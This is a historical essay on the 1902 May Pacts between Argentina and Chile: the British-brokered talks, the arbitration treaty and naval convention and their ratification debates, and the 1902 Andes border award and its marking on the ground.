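On 22 March 1902 Ernesto Tornquist, a Buenos Aires financier and a friend of Roca, telegraphed Barings, Argentina's bankers in London, that the new ships would ruin both Argentina and Chile. He asked Barings to persuade the British government to intervene at once, through its ministers in Santiago and Buenos Aires, so that both countries would cancel their purchases. He said he was convinced that both would accept. He also told Barings that Chile could cancel its battleships by paying a penalty, but according to Bóveda, Chile had no such option. Barings worked on the request with Rothschilds, Chile's bankers.

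The answer came four days later. The British government would use its good offices only if Argentina and Chile both agreed beforehand. A second telegram that day said private efforts were not enough. It advised Tornquist to arrange an unofficial conversation between Roca and Sir William Barrington, the British minister in Buenos Aires, and to try to have a similar conversation arranged in Chile.

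Tornquist relied on another friend for the Chilean side, Alberto del Solar, a former Chilean diplomat who lived in Buenos Aires and had fought in the War of the Pacific. Del Solar wrote to Eulogio Altamirano, a close adviser to Germán Riesco, Chile's president since 1901, and Altamirano obtained Riesco's consent. Altamirano replied on 9 April that he was ashamed to think how Europeans would laugh at countries as poor as theirs for behaving like great powers. He added that the Chilean government was ready to change course if Argentina would do the same.

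Roca probably met Barrington soon afterwards. Before the end of April, the new British minister in Santiago, Gerard Lowther, offered Chile his government's help in reaching a limit on armaments. He told the Chilean foreign minister that a similar effort was under way in Buenos Aires.

The naval convention, as printed in the collection *La paz chileno-arjentina* (Santiago, 1902), credits the "initiative" and good offices of the British government. Bóveda argues that the initiative was really Roca's and that Tornquist acted for him, and says that most historians agree. The telegrams are good evidence that the approach to London began with Tornquist. The evidence for Roca's part is weaker, because it rests mainly on his friendship with Tornquist and on how well the approach suited his policy. Del Solar, who made the story public in 1908, suggested that Tornquist had acted on his own. Del Solar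 had taken part himself and had his own claim to make, as did the Chilean politician Jorge Huneeus, who published a book the same year on what he called the true origin of the Pacts. Páramo de Isleño names Huneeus, Tornquist and British diplomacy as the channels through which peace came.

Del Solar wrote that however much Roca and Riesco wanted an agreement, neither would ever start negotiations, so the first step had to be private but authorised. Once both had quietly agreed, Britain could make the offer and neither president had to ask the other for peace.

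### What Britain wanted

Britain had its own reasons to help. It was the main creditor of both countries, and its investors owned railways, lighting companies and telegraph stations in Argentina that a war would have put at risk. Kneer (1966), in *Great Britain and the Caribbean, 1901-1913*, describes British interests in the western hemisphere at this time as mainly commercial and financial, and lists Argentina and Chile among the countries that received most of the British capital sent to Latin America. British shipyards profited from the race, but Chile's two battleships would bring in only a single sum of about £2.1 million, while British exports to South America averaged more than £19 million a year in the late 1890s.

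Britain was also still judging the border dispute, and a war would have wrecked the arbitration. In early 1902 a British commission under Sir Thomas Holdich arrived to inspect the disputed land.

Good offices let Britain protect these interests without proposing terms or promising to enforce them. It could not easily have used force even if it had wanted to. Kneer notes that when the commander of the British Pacific squadron complained in 1901 that he had too few ships, the Admiralty admitted that it could not be superior everywhere.

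### Terry goes to Santiago

Lowther and Barrington found both governments willing in principle to limit their navies. But as Couyoumdjian explains, both would do so only if they could solve the more basic problems between them.

The diplomats who had been handling those problems no longer trusted each other. At Christmas 1901 the Argentine minister in Santiago, Epifanio Portela, and the Chilean foreign minister, Eliodoro Yáñez, had signed documents to ease the tension. Expansionists in Buenos Aires attacked the terms, and feelings in both countries grew worse. Joaquín V. González, the Argentine interior minister, later told the Senate that Portela could not stay in Chile after what had happened, whatever explanations anyone gave. The speech is in González's *Obras completas* (1935).

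On 14 March 1902, eight days before Tornquist's telegram, Argentina appointed José Antonio Terry, a finance lawyer, to replace Portela. The timing supports the view that Roca was looking for a way out before Britain became involved. In Chile, José Francisco Vergara Donoso replaced Yáñez. Neither of the new men had taken part in the quarrel, and by then the Argentine press had begun to favour a settlement.

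Terry carried instructions from the Argentine foreign minister, Amancio Alcorta, which Dugini de De Cándido summarises in *Argentina*. Alcorta wrote that Argentina had armed only because Chile had. He wrote that the armed peace had to end some day, but Chile would have to take the first step towards disarmament. He saw two ways to improve matters, a general treaty of compulsory arbitration and an agreement to limit arms. He did not fully trust either, because an arbitration treaty would lapse as soon as war broke out and disarmament came with no guarantees.

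Even together, the two would leave the Pacific question open. Alcorta argued that if Chile gained strength from its settlements with Peru and Bolivia, Argentina would have to go on arming. He also gave Terry spoken instructions to commit himself to nothing, report everything he saw and suggest whatever he thought useful, but not to start a conversation about disarmament.

Chile, by contrast, wanted to settle its disputes with Peru and Bolivia in the north without Argentina siding with them. According to González, Terry soon noticed that the Chilean government thought the old quarrel with Argentina was fading, and wanted to end it so that it could concentrate on the Pacific question. Argentina could therefore offer to stay out of Chile's disputes with Peru and Bolivia, and Chile could promise in return not to use them to take more land than its treaties allowed.

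Terry met President Riesco on 26 April and telegraphed a detailed report to Buenos Aires. Riesco spoke at length about the harm the armed peace was doing to both countries, so Terry could discuss disarmament without raising it himself. Riesco said he wanted to remove every cause of dispute for good, and announced that Chile would give up any expansion into territory to which its treaties gave it no right. The two men discussed a general arbitration treaty to secure such promises. Dugini de De Cándido dates the foundations of the Pacts to this conversation, though settling the details took another month.

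### Three subjects at once

The negotiators first had to decide whether to begin with arbitration, the fleets or the Pacific question. The Argentine government concluded that they should negotiate all three together, because, as González told the Senate, the advantages of one agreement could make up for the weaknesses of another.

Each part of the bargain would have been hard to accept alone. A naval agreement alone would have left both countries with fewer ships and the same reasons to fight. An arbitration treaty alone would have left them buying warships while they waited for decisions, as they had done since 1896. If Argentina had only promised to stay out of the Pacific question, Chile would have got what it most wanted while its two battleships were still under construction. But negotiating all three together meant that failure on one could have stopped the other two.

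Alcorta died on 5 May, early in the talks. González became acting foreign minister and left Terry's instructions unchanged. The vice-president, Norberto Quirno Costa, later recalled that he and González used to meet at Roca's house with Bartolomé Mitre, a former president. They went through every point and sent orders to Terry only when all of them agreed. Zeballos, the former foreign minister who had offered to help the United States against Chile in 1892, fought hard against the agreements. Lacoste thinks he failed because leaders such as Mitre had greater prestige.

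Dugini de De Cándido considers the Pacific question the hardest part of the talks. Chile wanted reassurance that Argentina would not interfere, but Argentina did not want to approve in advance whatever Chile might take from Peru and Bolivia. In mid-May the Argentine government sent Terry an argument for avoiding this problem. Argentina had stayed neutral in the War of the Pacific without declaring its neutrality, and it had no need to declare it now. It could also leave open whether it recognised the land that Chile had acquired or might still acquire. The solution was for each government to state its own policy in a joint record. Argentina would say that it did not meddle in other countries' disputes, and Chile would say that it sought no territory beyond what its present and future treaties gave it.

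Bóveda thinks the naval terms were harder to agree on. Both historians may be right. In May the negotiators agreed on wording for the Pacific question, but they settled only the easier naval points, such as giving up the unfinished ships, and left the exact balance between the navies for later talks.

Chile also wanted the border decision soon. On 26 May Vergara Donoso wrote to Terry that if Argentina meant to use its right to submit another written statement, Chile hoped it would do so in a way that still let Britain decide before the end of the year. In a reply dated 28 May, the day the two men signed the Pacts, Terry agreed that the decision should come that year. He did not mention a further statement, and described the request more loosely, as one for Argentina to help the arbitrator in whatever way it thought best.

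## What the Pacts said and how they were ratified, May to September 1902

Vergara Donoso and Terry signed four documents in Santiago on 28 May 1902. The first was a Preliminary Act, in which each country stated its policy towards its neighbours. The others were a general treaty of arbitration, the naval convention and a short act asking Britain to mark the border on the ground. The two men also exchanged letters that day to explain a clause of the naval convention.

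Accounts of the Pacts describe the same documents but differ on how many agreements they contain. The encyclopedia article *May Pacts (1902)* counts four treaties. González, who defended the Pacts in the Argentine Senate, spoke of three, because Terry and Vergara Donoso had declared the Preliminary Act an integral part of the arbitration treaty. The Chilean Congress passed a law approving only two by name, the arbitration treaty and the naval convention.

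### What each country declared

The Preliminary Act is written as minutes of a conversation. Terry stated that Argentina had always tried to settle its disputes amicably, by respecting other nations' sovereignty and staying out of their internal affairs and foreign quarrels. He said it had no plans to expand its territory and would continue this policy. Chileans who remembered the Argentine deputies' vote of 1873 may have doubted his account of the past.

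Vergara Donoso replied that Chile had the same intentions and had often accepted arbitration. He said Chile sought no new territory either, except what might result from carrying out existing or later treaties. He added that the border no longer threatened peace, since both countries were waiting for Britain's decision.

The negotiators spent weeks wording the exception for treaties. González told the Senate that the first article of an early draft of the arbitration treaty had dealt with the Pacific question. In that article, Argentina would have recognised Chile's "jurisdiction" over the land Chile had taken from Peru and Bolivia, as a possible basis for acquiring it permanently. Argentina rejected the word because accepting it would have meant taking Chile's side on what the treaties with Peru and Bolivia allowed. It also rejected "neutrality", a term it thought applied to wartime, and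 suggested moving the subject into a separate declaration.

Argentina then proposed that Chile's exception cover only treaties already in force. Chile wanted an exception for land where its present control might become permanent sovereignty, and pressed for this almost to the end. The final text followed the Argentine version, with later treaties added at Chile's request. González said both sides understood these to be treaties that followed from the existing ones, and that spelling this out had seemed unnecessary. But he also described telegrams going back and forth over a single adjective, preposition or comma, so it is odd that the negotiators left out such an important qualification.

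Chile gained a formal statement that Argentina would not interfere in its disputes with Peru and Bolivia. Argentina gained a public promise that Chile would take no land except by treaty, and avoided endorsing any particular treaty. Neither promise was very firm. González told the senators that the Preliminary Act worked like the preamble to a law. It could help an arbitrator interpret the treaty, but it created only a moral obligation and left later Argentine governments free to choose their own policy on the Pacific question.

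### A judge for future disputes

In the arbitration treaty, the two countries agreed to arbitrate every dispute between them that they could not settle by direct negotiation. They exempted only disputes that affected either country's constitution. According to González, drafts of such treaties had usually also exempted questions of sovereignty, territory and national honour. He compared the new treaty with one that Britain and the United States had signed in 1897, which the American Senate had still not approved.

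This was a large change for Chile. At the Pan-American conference in Mexico a few months earlier, its delegates had argued that each state must judge for itself whether a dispute touched its honour or vital interests, and could refuse arbitration if it did. Article 2 protected what Chile cared about most by barring either country from reopening questions the two had already settled for good. An arbitrator could decide only whether such a settlement was valid, what it meant and whether both sides had carried it out.

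The treaty also named an arbitrator, which the promise of 1856 had not done. Article 3 appointed the British government, or the Swiss government if either country broke off friendly relations with Britain. Under Articles 4 and 5, the two governments would try to agree on the exact question and the arbitrator's powers. If they failed, either could go to the arbitrator on its own, and the arbitrator would define the question and set the time, place and procedure. A government could therefore no longer delay arbitration by refusing to agree on the question.

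The arbitrator would decide by international law, unless the parties asked for special rules or a compromise, and would have to give reasons. It would also set a deadline for carrying out the decision and settle any dispute over how to do so. The parties could not appeal. They could ask for a review only before that deadline, and only if the decision rested on a forged or altered document or on an error of fact evident from the case papers. The only guarantee of compliance was "the honour of the signatory nations".

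The treaty would last ten years from the exchange of ratifications and then renew for successive ten-year terms unless one party gave notice at least six months before a term ended. The negotiators did not state who would decide whether a dispute affected a constitution. Article 7 only partly filled this gap, by letting the arbitrator rule on whether the parties had submitted a particular question to it.

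González gave several reasons for choosing Britain. It already knew the history of the border dispute, which a court assembled for a single case would have to learn. The only charts in use on the River Plate were British, so the Admiralty would understand why Argentina needed one fleet for its rivers and another for the sea. He also cited the peace of 1828 between Argentina and Brazil, which Britain had mediated and which created an independent Uruguay. Both countries had promised to notify Britain before resuming fighting over it, and in more than seventy years Britain had not abused that position.

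He also admitted that one reason was lingering distrust between the two countries, each of which wanted a guarantee that the other could not escape.

In a one-paragraph act on the border, the two governments asked Britain to appoint a commission to mark on the ground whatever line Britain decided. The commission would replace the two countries' own experts, whose arguments over landmarks might otherwise have resumed after the decision.

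### The naval convention

The naval convention had five articles, including one on ratification. In Article 1, both governments gave up the warships they had under construction, two battleships for Chile and two armoured cruisers for Argentina. They also gave up new purchases *por ahora* ("for now"). The English text in *The Limitation of Armaments* (Wehberg, 1921) has "from henceforth" instead, which makes a temporary pause sound permanent.

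The same article required Argentina and Chile to reduce their existing fleets within a year of exchanging ratifications. They would keep negotiating until they reached a *discreta equivalencia*, which the English version translates as a "just balance". The Spanish adjective suggests prudence or moderation more than justice, and a rough equality would be enough.

Under Article 2, neither country would increase its naval armaments for five years without giving the other eighteen months' notice. Coastal and port fortifications were exempt, as were floating craft meant only to defend coasts and ports, "such as submarines, etc." Article 3 barred the two countries from disposing of ships under the convention to any country that had an unsettled dispute with either of them, so Argentina could not, for example, hand a surplus cruiser to Peru. Article 4 extended the unfinished ships' delivery dates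 by two months to give the governments time to transfer the contracts.

The negotiators left several points undefined. They did not say whether a just balance meant equal tonnage, equal numbers of armoured ships or something else, although the fleets looked equal in tonnage and very unequal in numbers of armoured ships. They left the choice of which ships to give up to the January 1903 agreement. They also did not set the day on which the five years began, or say whether new guns or thicker armour on an old ship counted as an increase.

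The exemption for coastal defence was just as loose. A government could argue that torpedo boats, like those in Argentina's February manoeuvres, were meant only for defence, but such boats could also go to sea with a fleet. The convention did not limit armies or provide for inspections.

In their letters of 28 May, Vergara Donoso and Terry addressed the most obvious of these gaps by agreeing that the arbitrator would decide how to carry out the reduction if the two governments could not. Terry added in his reply that this would apply to differences the governments could not settle directly within the year. Britain might therefore have to decide what a "just balance" was, with no guidance beyond the phrase itself.

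### Eighteen months' notice

The rule in Article 2 was closer to a compulsory warning than to a freeze. If one government had decided at the beginning of January 1904 to enlarge its fleet, it would have had to notify the other at once and wait until July 1905 to do so. To add a ship in January 1904, it would have had to give notice in July 1902, before the convention was in force.

Its rival could use the eighteen months to respond. If it gave its own notice the following day, it would be free to expand one day after the first country. In the meantime it could arrange loans, ask shipyards for prices and train crews. It could enlarge its army, and it could build coastal batteries and buy submarines immediately because both were exempt. It could also complain to the arbitrator that the planned ships would upset the just balance.

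How much delay the rule caused depended on what counted as an increase. If a ship counted only when it arrived, a government could give notice on the day it signed the contract. Most large warships took longer than eighteen months to build, so the notice would run out before the ship was ready and would not delay delivery. If signing the contract counted, a ship ordered in July 1905 would probably not arrive until the middle of 1907, about when the five years ended.

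On either reading, the rule mattered most for ships that a yard had already started or finished, like the *Garibaldi* and the *Chacabuco*. With eighteen months' notice of such a purchase, the rival could order a new ship in reply and receive it at least as soon.

Advance notice can also be dangerous. A notice given in 1904 could have revived the temptation, felt in 1898, to attack before the other side's ships arrived. But Chile had no time in 1898 to match Argentina's new cruisers, whereas a government with eighteen months' notice could usually buy comparable ships.

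The rule also lost its force well before it expired. If the five years ran from the signing, they would end in May 1907. A government that wanted new ships after November 1905 could then simply wait for the rule to expire, because the notice period would end no sooner. If the five years ran from the exchange of ratifications in September 1902, that date would move to March 1906. Unlike the arbitration treaty, the naval convention had no renewal clause.

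### Was it the first?

Some writers call the naval convention the first modern treaty to limit navies. It came 85 years after the Rush-Bagot agreement, which limited British and American warships on the Great Lakes. Britain and the United States had fought there in the War of 1812, and late in 1815 James Monroe, the American secretary of state, proposed a limit to keep both sides from adding more ships. In April 1817 Richard Rush, the acting secretary of state, and Charles Bagot, the British minister in Washington, agreed that each side would keep one vessel on Lake Ontario and two on the upper lakes. No vessel could exceed 100 tons or carry more than one eighteen-pound cannon.

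Rush and Bagot's agreement was in some ways more exact than Terry and Vergara Donoso's. It specified the number, size and guns of the warships each side could keep on the lakes, required both sides to dismantle all their others there and prohibited new ones. It had no end date, but either side could withdraw on six months' notice. Wehberg reports that in 1909 the United States had ten vessels on the lakes, in breach of the agreement, yet the Canadian government still considered itself bound by it.

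Another precedent dates from 1856, after the Crimean War, when Russia and Turkey each agreed to keep no more than six steamships of up to 800 tons and four smaller vessels on the Black Sea. The other powers at the peace conference had pressed both to accept this limit, and Russia renounced it in 1870.

Among the agreements that Wehberg collects, the naval convention between Argentina and Chile is the earliest in which countries limited their whole navies when neither had just lost a war. The earlier agreements of 1817 and 1856 applied only to particular waters. Under the 1817 agreement, Britain and the United States could still build as many ships as they liked for the open sea.

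Larger powers had recently tried and failed to agree on naval limits. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, a Russian naval officer, Captain Scheine, proposed that governments hold their naval budgets steady for three years and publish in advance the total tonnage they meant to build. Delegates from Britain, France, the United States and other countries objected that a government could not promise what its parliament would spend. Three years later, the Pacts' opponents in Santiago made much the same argument.

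### Doubts in both countries

The Argentine Senate considered the agreements one at a time, starting with the act on the border. In González's account, the main critic was a senator for Jujuy, a province next to Bolivia. He reviewed Chile's record of keeping its promises and argued that the Preliminary Act restrained only Argentina. He said Chile could still expand through new treaties, and he expected it to absorb Bolivia with the help of a railway.

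González replied that Chile had failed to settle its dispute with Bolivia in twenty years and was unlikely to take over the whole country in five. Argentina was also planning a railway into Bolivia, which he thought would give Bolivian goods their best route to Europe. He also told the Senate that the declaration did not stop Argentina from gaining territory by lawful means, or from one day helping to judge other countries' disputes.

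These answers may have reassured Argentine senators but were bound to worry Chileans. If Argentina had kept its freedom of action on the Pacific question and could take Chile to arbitration over any dispute, Argentina might ask Britain to rule on Chile's treatment of Peru. The words "or treaties concluded later" did not protect Chile against that.

Argentina, for its part, worried that a just balance might oblige it to sell some of its modern armoured ships, because it had more of them than Chile. Zeballos was still campaigning against the Pacts.

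On 10 July Terry and Vergara Donoso signed an Explanatory Act to remove what they called slight doubts in both countries. The first of its two main points was that neither country had a right to interfere in, or seek arbitration over, how the other carried out its existing treaties or treaties that followed from them. This gave Chile what González had avoided giving it in the Senate. It also put into writing the limit on "later" treaties that he had said both sides understood.

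Second, the two countries did not have to sell ships to reach a just balance. They could disarm some or use other means, so that each kept the fleet it needed. Chile needed one for its "natural defence and permanent destiny" in the Pacific, and Argentina needed one for the Atlantic and the River Plate. This point addressed the Argentine worry, but it alarmed some Chileans more than anything signed in May.

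By then both senates had voted. The Chilean Senate had approved the Pacts unanimously on 20 June, with 18 senators present, and the Argentine Senate followed a week later. Only the two lower houses had the Explanatory Act when they voted. The Argentine deputies approved the Pacts by 62 votes to 5 at the end of July.

### Fifty-one days in Santiago

The Chilean Chamber of Deputies took much longer. It received the Pacts on 21 June and began debating them in secret on 14 July. *La paz chileno-arjentina*, which favours the Pacts, blames the delay on five or six deputies and records their tactics day by day. They raised points of order, demanded public sessions and asked questions about relations with Peru. Some deputies wanted the Senate to consider the Explanatory Act before the Chamber voted. This was a fair request, since the act had changed the meaning of what the senators had already approved.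 The Chamber voted 24 to 1 against debating one such proposal in public.

On 8 August the newspaper *El Ferrocarril* published a manifesto by five of the opponents, Ramón Serrano Montaner, Alfredo Irarrázaval, Eduardo Phillips, Daniel Rioseco and Gonzalo Bulnes. They argued that Argentina had evaded its 1856, 1881 and 1896 agreements with Chile, and that Chile had needed to raise an army in 1898 to get its case heard, even though Britain had already been named as arbitrator. They concluded that another agreement was worth little without a fleet to back it.

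The deputies also thought that compulsory arbitration with Argentina would make it hard to refuse the same to Peru and Bolivia. Chile had just spent money and diplomatic effort in Mexico to defeat that idea. They argued that the constitution gave Congress the power to fix the size of the armed forces each year, and that the Pacts handed this power to King Edward VII. Chile would have to plead its case in London before it could change a ship's guns. British companies already dominated Chile's nitrate industry and coastal shipping, and the deputies called the result a poorly disguised protectorate.

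Their naval argument was the most serious. They cited official reports that put the Argentine fleet's fighting power at 2.26 times Chile's, and thought the true ratio might be four to one once armour and other protection were included. They did not explain the method behind these figures, which are much less favourable to Chile than a comparison of tonnage. But they had a point about timing. They expected Chile's two battleships to restore the balance even after Argentina received its new cruisers, so cancelling all four ships left Chile at its weakest.

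Argentina could have corrected this by selling some of its older ships, and the deputies said the public had believed this when it accepted the Pacts. After the Explanatory Act, Argentina needed only to disarm them, and a well-run navy could have a disarmed ship ready for war again within 24 hours. The deputies asked how the two sides could become equal if "I have two, you have four: I cannot buy and you cannot sell."

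The sum left out the notice rule, which allowed Chile to buy more ships if it waited. The deputies seem to have read the promise in Article 1 to make no purchases "for now" as overriding that rule, a reading the wording does not rule out.

Their argument about Bolivia also had some force. Chile had only a truce with Bolivia. If Bolivia ended it, Chile would have no treaty in force on which to base a claim to more land, and might have to fight while also under threat from the Argentine fleet. Any war would presumably end in a new treaty, which the Preliminary Act allowed for. But the Explanatory Act exempted from arbitration only treaties that followed from existing ones, and it was doubtful whether a treaty made after the truce collapsed would qualify.

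The Chamber met at ten in the morning on Sunday 10 August to try to finish the debate. One opponent proposed discussing Santiago's sewers and the regulation of insurance companies instead. Rioseco spoke at length about a plan to recruit doctors in Europe to supervise hospital autopsies. That evening, after the foreign minister gave private explanations, the deputies agreed to end the debate the next day.

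On 11 August the deputies approved the arbitration treaty by 59 votes to 7 and the naval convention by 53 to 13. Sixty-six deputies voted each time, so about six probably accepted Britain as judge of any dispute with Argentina but did not trust the naval terms.

The politician Julio Zegers began publishing a reply to the manifesto the day after the vote. He pointed out that Argentina had lost two land disputes, with Brazil and Paraguay, that American presidents arbitrated, and had obeyed both decisions. Even Britain had paid the United States 15.5 million dollars in 1872, when a tribunal held it responsible for damage by the *Alabama*, a warship built in England for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. He answered the constitutional objection by arguing that Congress was using its power over the armed forces when it approved a limit on them. The delegates at The Hague could have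 done the same by making their promises subject to a vote at home.

Zegers was less convincing about the fleets. He correctly argued that Argentina's superiority predated the convention, but the deputies' complaint was that the convention would preserve it. His better answer was that Peru had been hoping for Argentine help, which Argentina had now publicly promised not to give. If Chile no longer had to prepare for three enemies at once, it could accept a weaker fleet.

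The US State Department's *List of papers, with subjects of correspondence*, records that the American minister in Buenos Aires was reporting on celebrations by 1 September, and that the legation in Santiago reported the exchange of ratifications on 22 September. The exchange came almost two months after the deadline in the naval convention, which had allowed sixty days from signing. The two governments now had a year to reduce their fleets and sixty days to ask Britain and Switzerland to serve as arbitrators.

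## The border award of November 1902

The British tribunal agreed on a border before Argentina and Chile exchanged ratifications of the Pacts in September 1902. Its three members met in London on 1 August, for the first time in more than two years. According to the minutes of the Tribunal of Arbitration, Sir Thomas Holdich, recently back from the disputed land, described a line. The other two accepted it after some discussion and asked him to write it out in detail, with maps.

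Lord Macnaghten, one of Britain's senior appeal judges, presided. Major-General Sir John Ardagh was the army's Director of Military Intelligence. Holdich, a colonel in the Royal Engineers and a vice-president of the Royal Geographical Society, had long experience of marking frontiers and was the only one of the three to inspect the land.

### The two cases

Chile presented its full case at the start, when the secretary of its London legation read out a nineteen-chapter statement over three sittings in May 1899. The Argentine minister read a short statement asking the tribunal to establish the geographical facts before it heard his country's detailed arguments. Argentina expected that anyone who saw the mountains would recognise them as the border.

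Argentina based its best argument on the order of the sentences in the 1881 treaty. The first sentence makes the Andes the border, and only the next says which crests to follow, so a surveyor had to find the range first and then look for the dividing crests inside it. The two countries' experts had told their surveyors to work in exactly this way in January 1894. In its last written statement, Argentina added that Diego Barros Arana, the Chilean expert, later tried to leave out the first half of that instruction when drafting a joint record.

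Argentina could also support its case with Chile's own words. Chile's early constitutions had placed the country's eastern limit at the Andes. In 1874, when Chile and Bolivia agreed on a border at the water-parting of the Andes, a Chilean minister explained that this meant the highest crests "and nothing else". Argentina answered the objection that rivers cut through the range by pointing out that other mountain borders had similar gaps. The frontier along the Transylvanian Alps followed the crest and crossed the river Aluta where the river cut through the mountains.

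Chile's best argument was still Barros Arana's practical one, that surveyors could find its line by following the water. According to a summary in International Law Reports' *Laguna del Desierto Arbitration*, Chile told the tribunal that the real water-parting should prevail over any map, including Chile's own. It also argued that ignorance of a region was no reason to abandon the rule there.

Argentina's proposed line was less consistent than Chile's. Jara Fernández, in *Thomas H. Holdich y los inicios de la política antártica chilena*, quotes a Chilean newspaper's complaint that Argentina had proposed one line in 1897, another in 1898 and a third in 1900, while Chile had kept to one throughout. But Chile had to argue, against the treaty's opening words, that the Andes were not "paramount" and that the border could run outside them.

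Both governments were asking for a ruling on what the treaty meant. In their 1896 agreement, they had entrusted Britain with the treaty's "strict application".

### Holdich among the settlers

Holdich travelled 8,550 kilometres in 97 days, according to a newspaper report that Jara Fernández quotes. Francisco Moreno, the Argentine expert, went with him. *Arbitraje y colonización en el territorio de Última Esperanza, 1896-1906* (Cofré Osorio and Farías Cárdenas, 2015) notes that Moreno had spent three years in London working on the case and knew Holdich well. It also describes press rumours that Holdich's visit might favour one of the two countries.

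On 29 April 1902 Holdich reached the 16 de Octubre valley, where a mainly Welsh colony had lived since 1888. The valley's rivers drain to the Pacific, so Chile's rule for drawing the border would have made it Chilean. People in the area now commemorate 30 April as the day of a plebiscite. Cholila Online's *Trevelin recuerda este sábado el 120 aniversario del plebiscito de 1902* (2022) reports that Holdich organised a vote and the settlers chose Argentina, even though Chile had offered each family a league of land. According to the travel article *More than 100 years since the referendum*, his commission asked the families whose sovereignty they recognised.

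More careful accounts describe a petition instead. Gómez (2019), in *¿Qué pasó un 30 de abril de 1902?*, writes that Moreno arranged for Holdich to meet the settlers, who handed him a request to settle the dispute in Argentina's favour. According to the Argentine geographical society GAEA, this happened at a tea and concert in the colony's school, and the settlers signed a document asking for an end to the dispute so that they could get their land titles from the Argentine government. Holdich may well have asked people which country they preferred, but a formal vote is unlikely. The tribunal mentioned neither a vote nor the settlers' wishes in its report, and its task was to apply a treaty.

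Holdich also had to judge the maps. The United Nations' *Argentine-Chile Frontier Case* (1966), which contains a later court's report on part of the same border, quotes his opinion that the Argentine surveyors had done "good, honest work throughout". The Chileans, he wrote, had almost no topography to show. This was partly because Chile claimed the water-parting as the border, so it had less need to map the peaks. The tribunal therefore had to draw its compromise almost entirely on Argentine maps.

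Argentina sent its last statement on 20 September, seven weeks after the tribunal had agreed on the line, and further maps followed in October and November. The members amended their draft report on 10 November, so the new material could still have changed some details, but they probably used it mainly as a base for drawing the border.

### A treaty that did not fit the land

The tribunal signed its report on 19 November, and Edward VII made the award the next day. He had become arbitrator when Queen Victoria died in 1901. Both texts are in the United Nations' *The Cordillera of the Andes Boundary Case* (1902). The reasoning takes up eight short paragraphs, numbered 10 to 17.

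The tribunal began by describing the two claims as different kinds of line. A border along summits may be uncertain unless somebody lists every summit, whereas surveyors can trace a water-parting once they know which river basins it separates. The tribunal accepted this practical point of Chile's, but only "in the abstract".

The tribunal then turned to the south, where recent surveys had shown how far the two lines diverged. It concluded that the lines were often irreconcilable there and that neither fully matched the spirit of the agreements. The members unanimously found the agreements' wording ambiguous enough to support either side's interpretation.

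The members said that the terms of the treaty were not only ambiguous but "inapplicable to the geographical conditions". The second problem mattered more, because a judge can choose the better reading of an ambiguous sentence, but not if neither reading suits the land. In paragraph 16 the members therefore said that their task was not simply to decide which line was right, but to find the border that best interpreted the intention of the agreements, within the limits of the two extreme claims. In paragraph 17 they declined to pass judgment on either side's argument.

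This reasoning explains why the tribunal compromised, but not why it put the border where it did. The members never said what they took the intention of the 1881 treaty to be, or how it led them to the line they chose. It is also doubtful whether a compromise counts as "strict application" of a treaty. The tribunal did stay within the two claims, so neither country lost land that the other had not asked for.

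### Who received what

The tribunal divided the disputed border into four regions.

| Region | To Argentina | To Chile |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Pass, near 27° south | Land east of the water-parting between the pass and Mount Tres Cruces | Land west of it |
| Lake Lácar, near 40° | The lake and the basin around it | The valley of the river Huahum below the border |
| Pérez Rosales Pass to Lake Viedma, about 41° to 49° | Upper basins of the Manso, Puelo, Futaleufú, Palena and Pico; eastern parts of Lakes Buenos Aires, Pueyrredón and San Martín | Lower basins of those rivers; all of the Cisnes and nearly all of the Aisén; western parts of the three lakes |
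| Última Esperanza, about 51° to 52° | Land east of a line from the Sierra Baguales over Mount Cazador | The Pacific inlets and most of the pasture near them |

The award gave Chile more land overall, but Argentina received more of the land that people wanted to farm. Cofré Osorio and Farías Cárdenas put Chile's share at about 54,000 square kilometres, or 57 per cent of the total, and Argentina's at 40,000. They do not divide these figures among the four regions, but they do list the main fertile valleys. The Argentine valleys on their list add up to some 6,700 square kilometres, including 960 in the 16 de Octubre valley and 930 each in Cholila and on the Pico. The Chilean valleys add up to about 4,000, more than half of it in Última Esperanza, although they give Chile's total as 3,170.

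The tribunal acknowledged taking settlers into account in two areas. It gave Chile the Aisén basin but gave Argentina an area near the river's source that included a settlement called Koslowsky. In Última Esperanza it told the surveyors to respect existing claims as far as possible. It did not explain its other choices in this way, but the upper valleys it gave to Argentina included the Welsh colony and several other places where Argentines had settled.

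### Cutting a river in two

The Palena shows how the tribunal compromised. The river, whose upper part Argentines call the Carrenleufú or Corcovado, flows east out of Lake General Paz, then curves north and west through the Andes to the Pacific. Chile's rule would have given Chile the whole river, because all its water reaches the Pacific. A border along the highest chain would have crossed the river roughly 50 kilometres west of the present border, leaving Chile only the lowest stretch.

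The tribunal picked a point between these two lines, at about 71°47' west, where the smaller Encuentro River joins the Palena. Argentina received everything upstream of that point and Chile everything downstream. To the north, the tribunal picked a similar point on the Futaleufú. It connected the two points along the ridge that separates the upper valleys of both rivers from the lower ones, so the border crosses no stream between the two rivers.

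The award combined the two countries' methods. Like Argentina's line, the border cut across rivers that flow to the Pacific. Between the crossings it followed water-partings, which gave surveyors a line they could find on the ground, as Chile had wanted. The tribunal could give Chile more of a valley by moving a crossing upstream, or give Argentina more by moving it downstream. It could also leave a whole river in one country, as it did with the Cisnes.

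The border crossed open water on the three large lakes. On Lake Buenos Aires, for example, the tribunal drew a straight line from a headland on the northern shore to the mouth of the river Jeinemeni on the southern shore.

### Pillars in a hurry

Holdich went back to South America in December to mark the border, as the two governments had asked in May. He had agreed with Moreno and the Chilean expert, Alejandro Bertrand, that obvious ridges needed no pillars. His officers would put up pillars only at river and lake crossings, on passes and in open country.

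Holdich divided the work among four British captains, Dickson, Thompson, Robertson and Crosthwait. Representatives of both republics went with each captain to survey the pillar sites and help transport the pillars, but the captain settled any dispute. Holdich told his officers to refer only very serious discrepancies to him and not to let the work stop while they waited for a reply, writing that "time is an all important consideration."

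The hurry affected how well the border was marked on the Palena. On 2 March 1903 Captain Dickson put up pillar 16 opposite a small stream that everyone in his party took for the Encuentro. A week later, he concluded from new maps that he was probably too far east. On 16 March he put up a pillar about five kilometres downstream, opposite the river still called the Encuentro. Frey, the senior Argentine with him, had suspected that the right river was even further west, but could not get through the mountains to check.

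Frey had a point, because the Argentine map that the tribunal used had given the name Encuentro to a different river, the Salto, and drawn part of its course by guesswork. In its report, the tribunal told the surveyors to follow the Encuentro to its source on the mountain Cerro Virgen. A branch of the Salto rises there, but the real Encuentro never reaches the mountain. Holdich had travelled around the outside of the Palena's great bend in 1902 and had no time to explore the land within it. Explorers discovered the mistake within a few years, but the two countries did not get a ruling on it until 1966.

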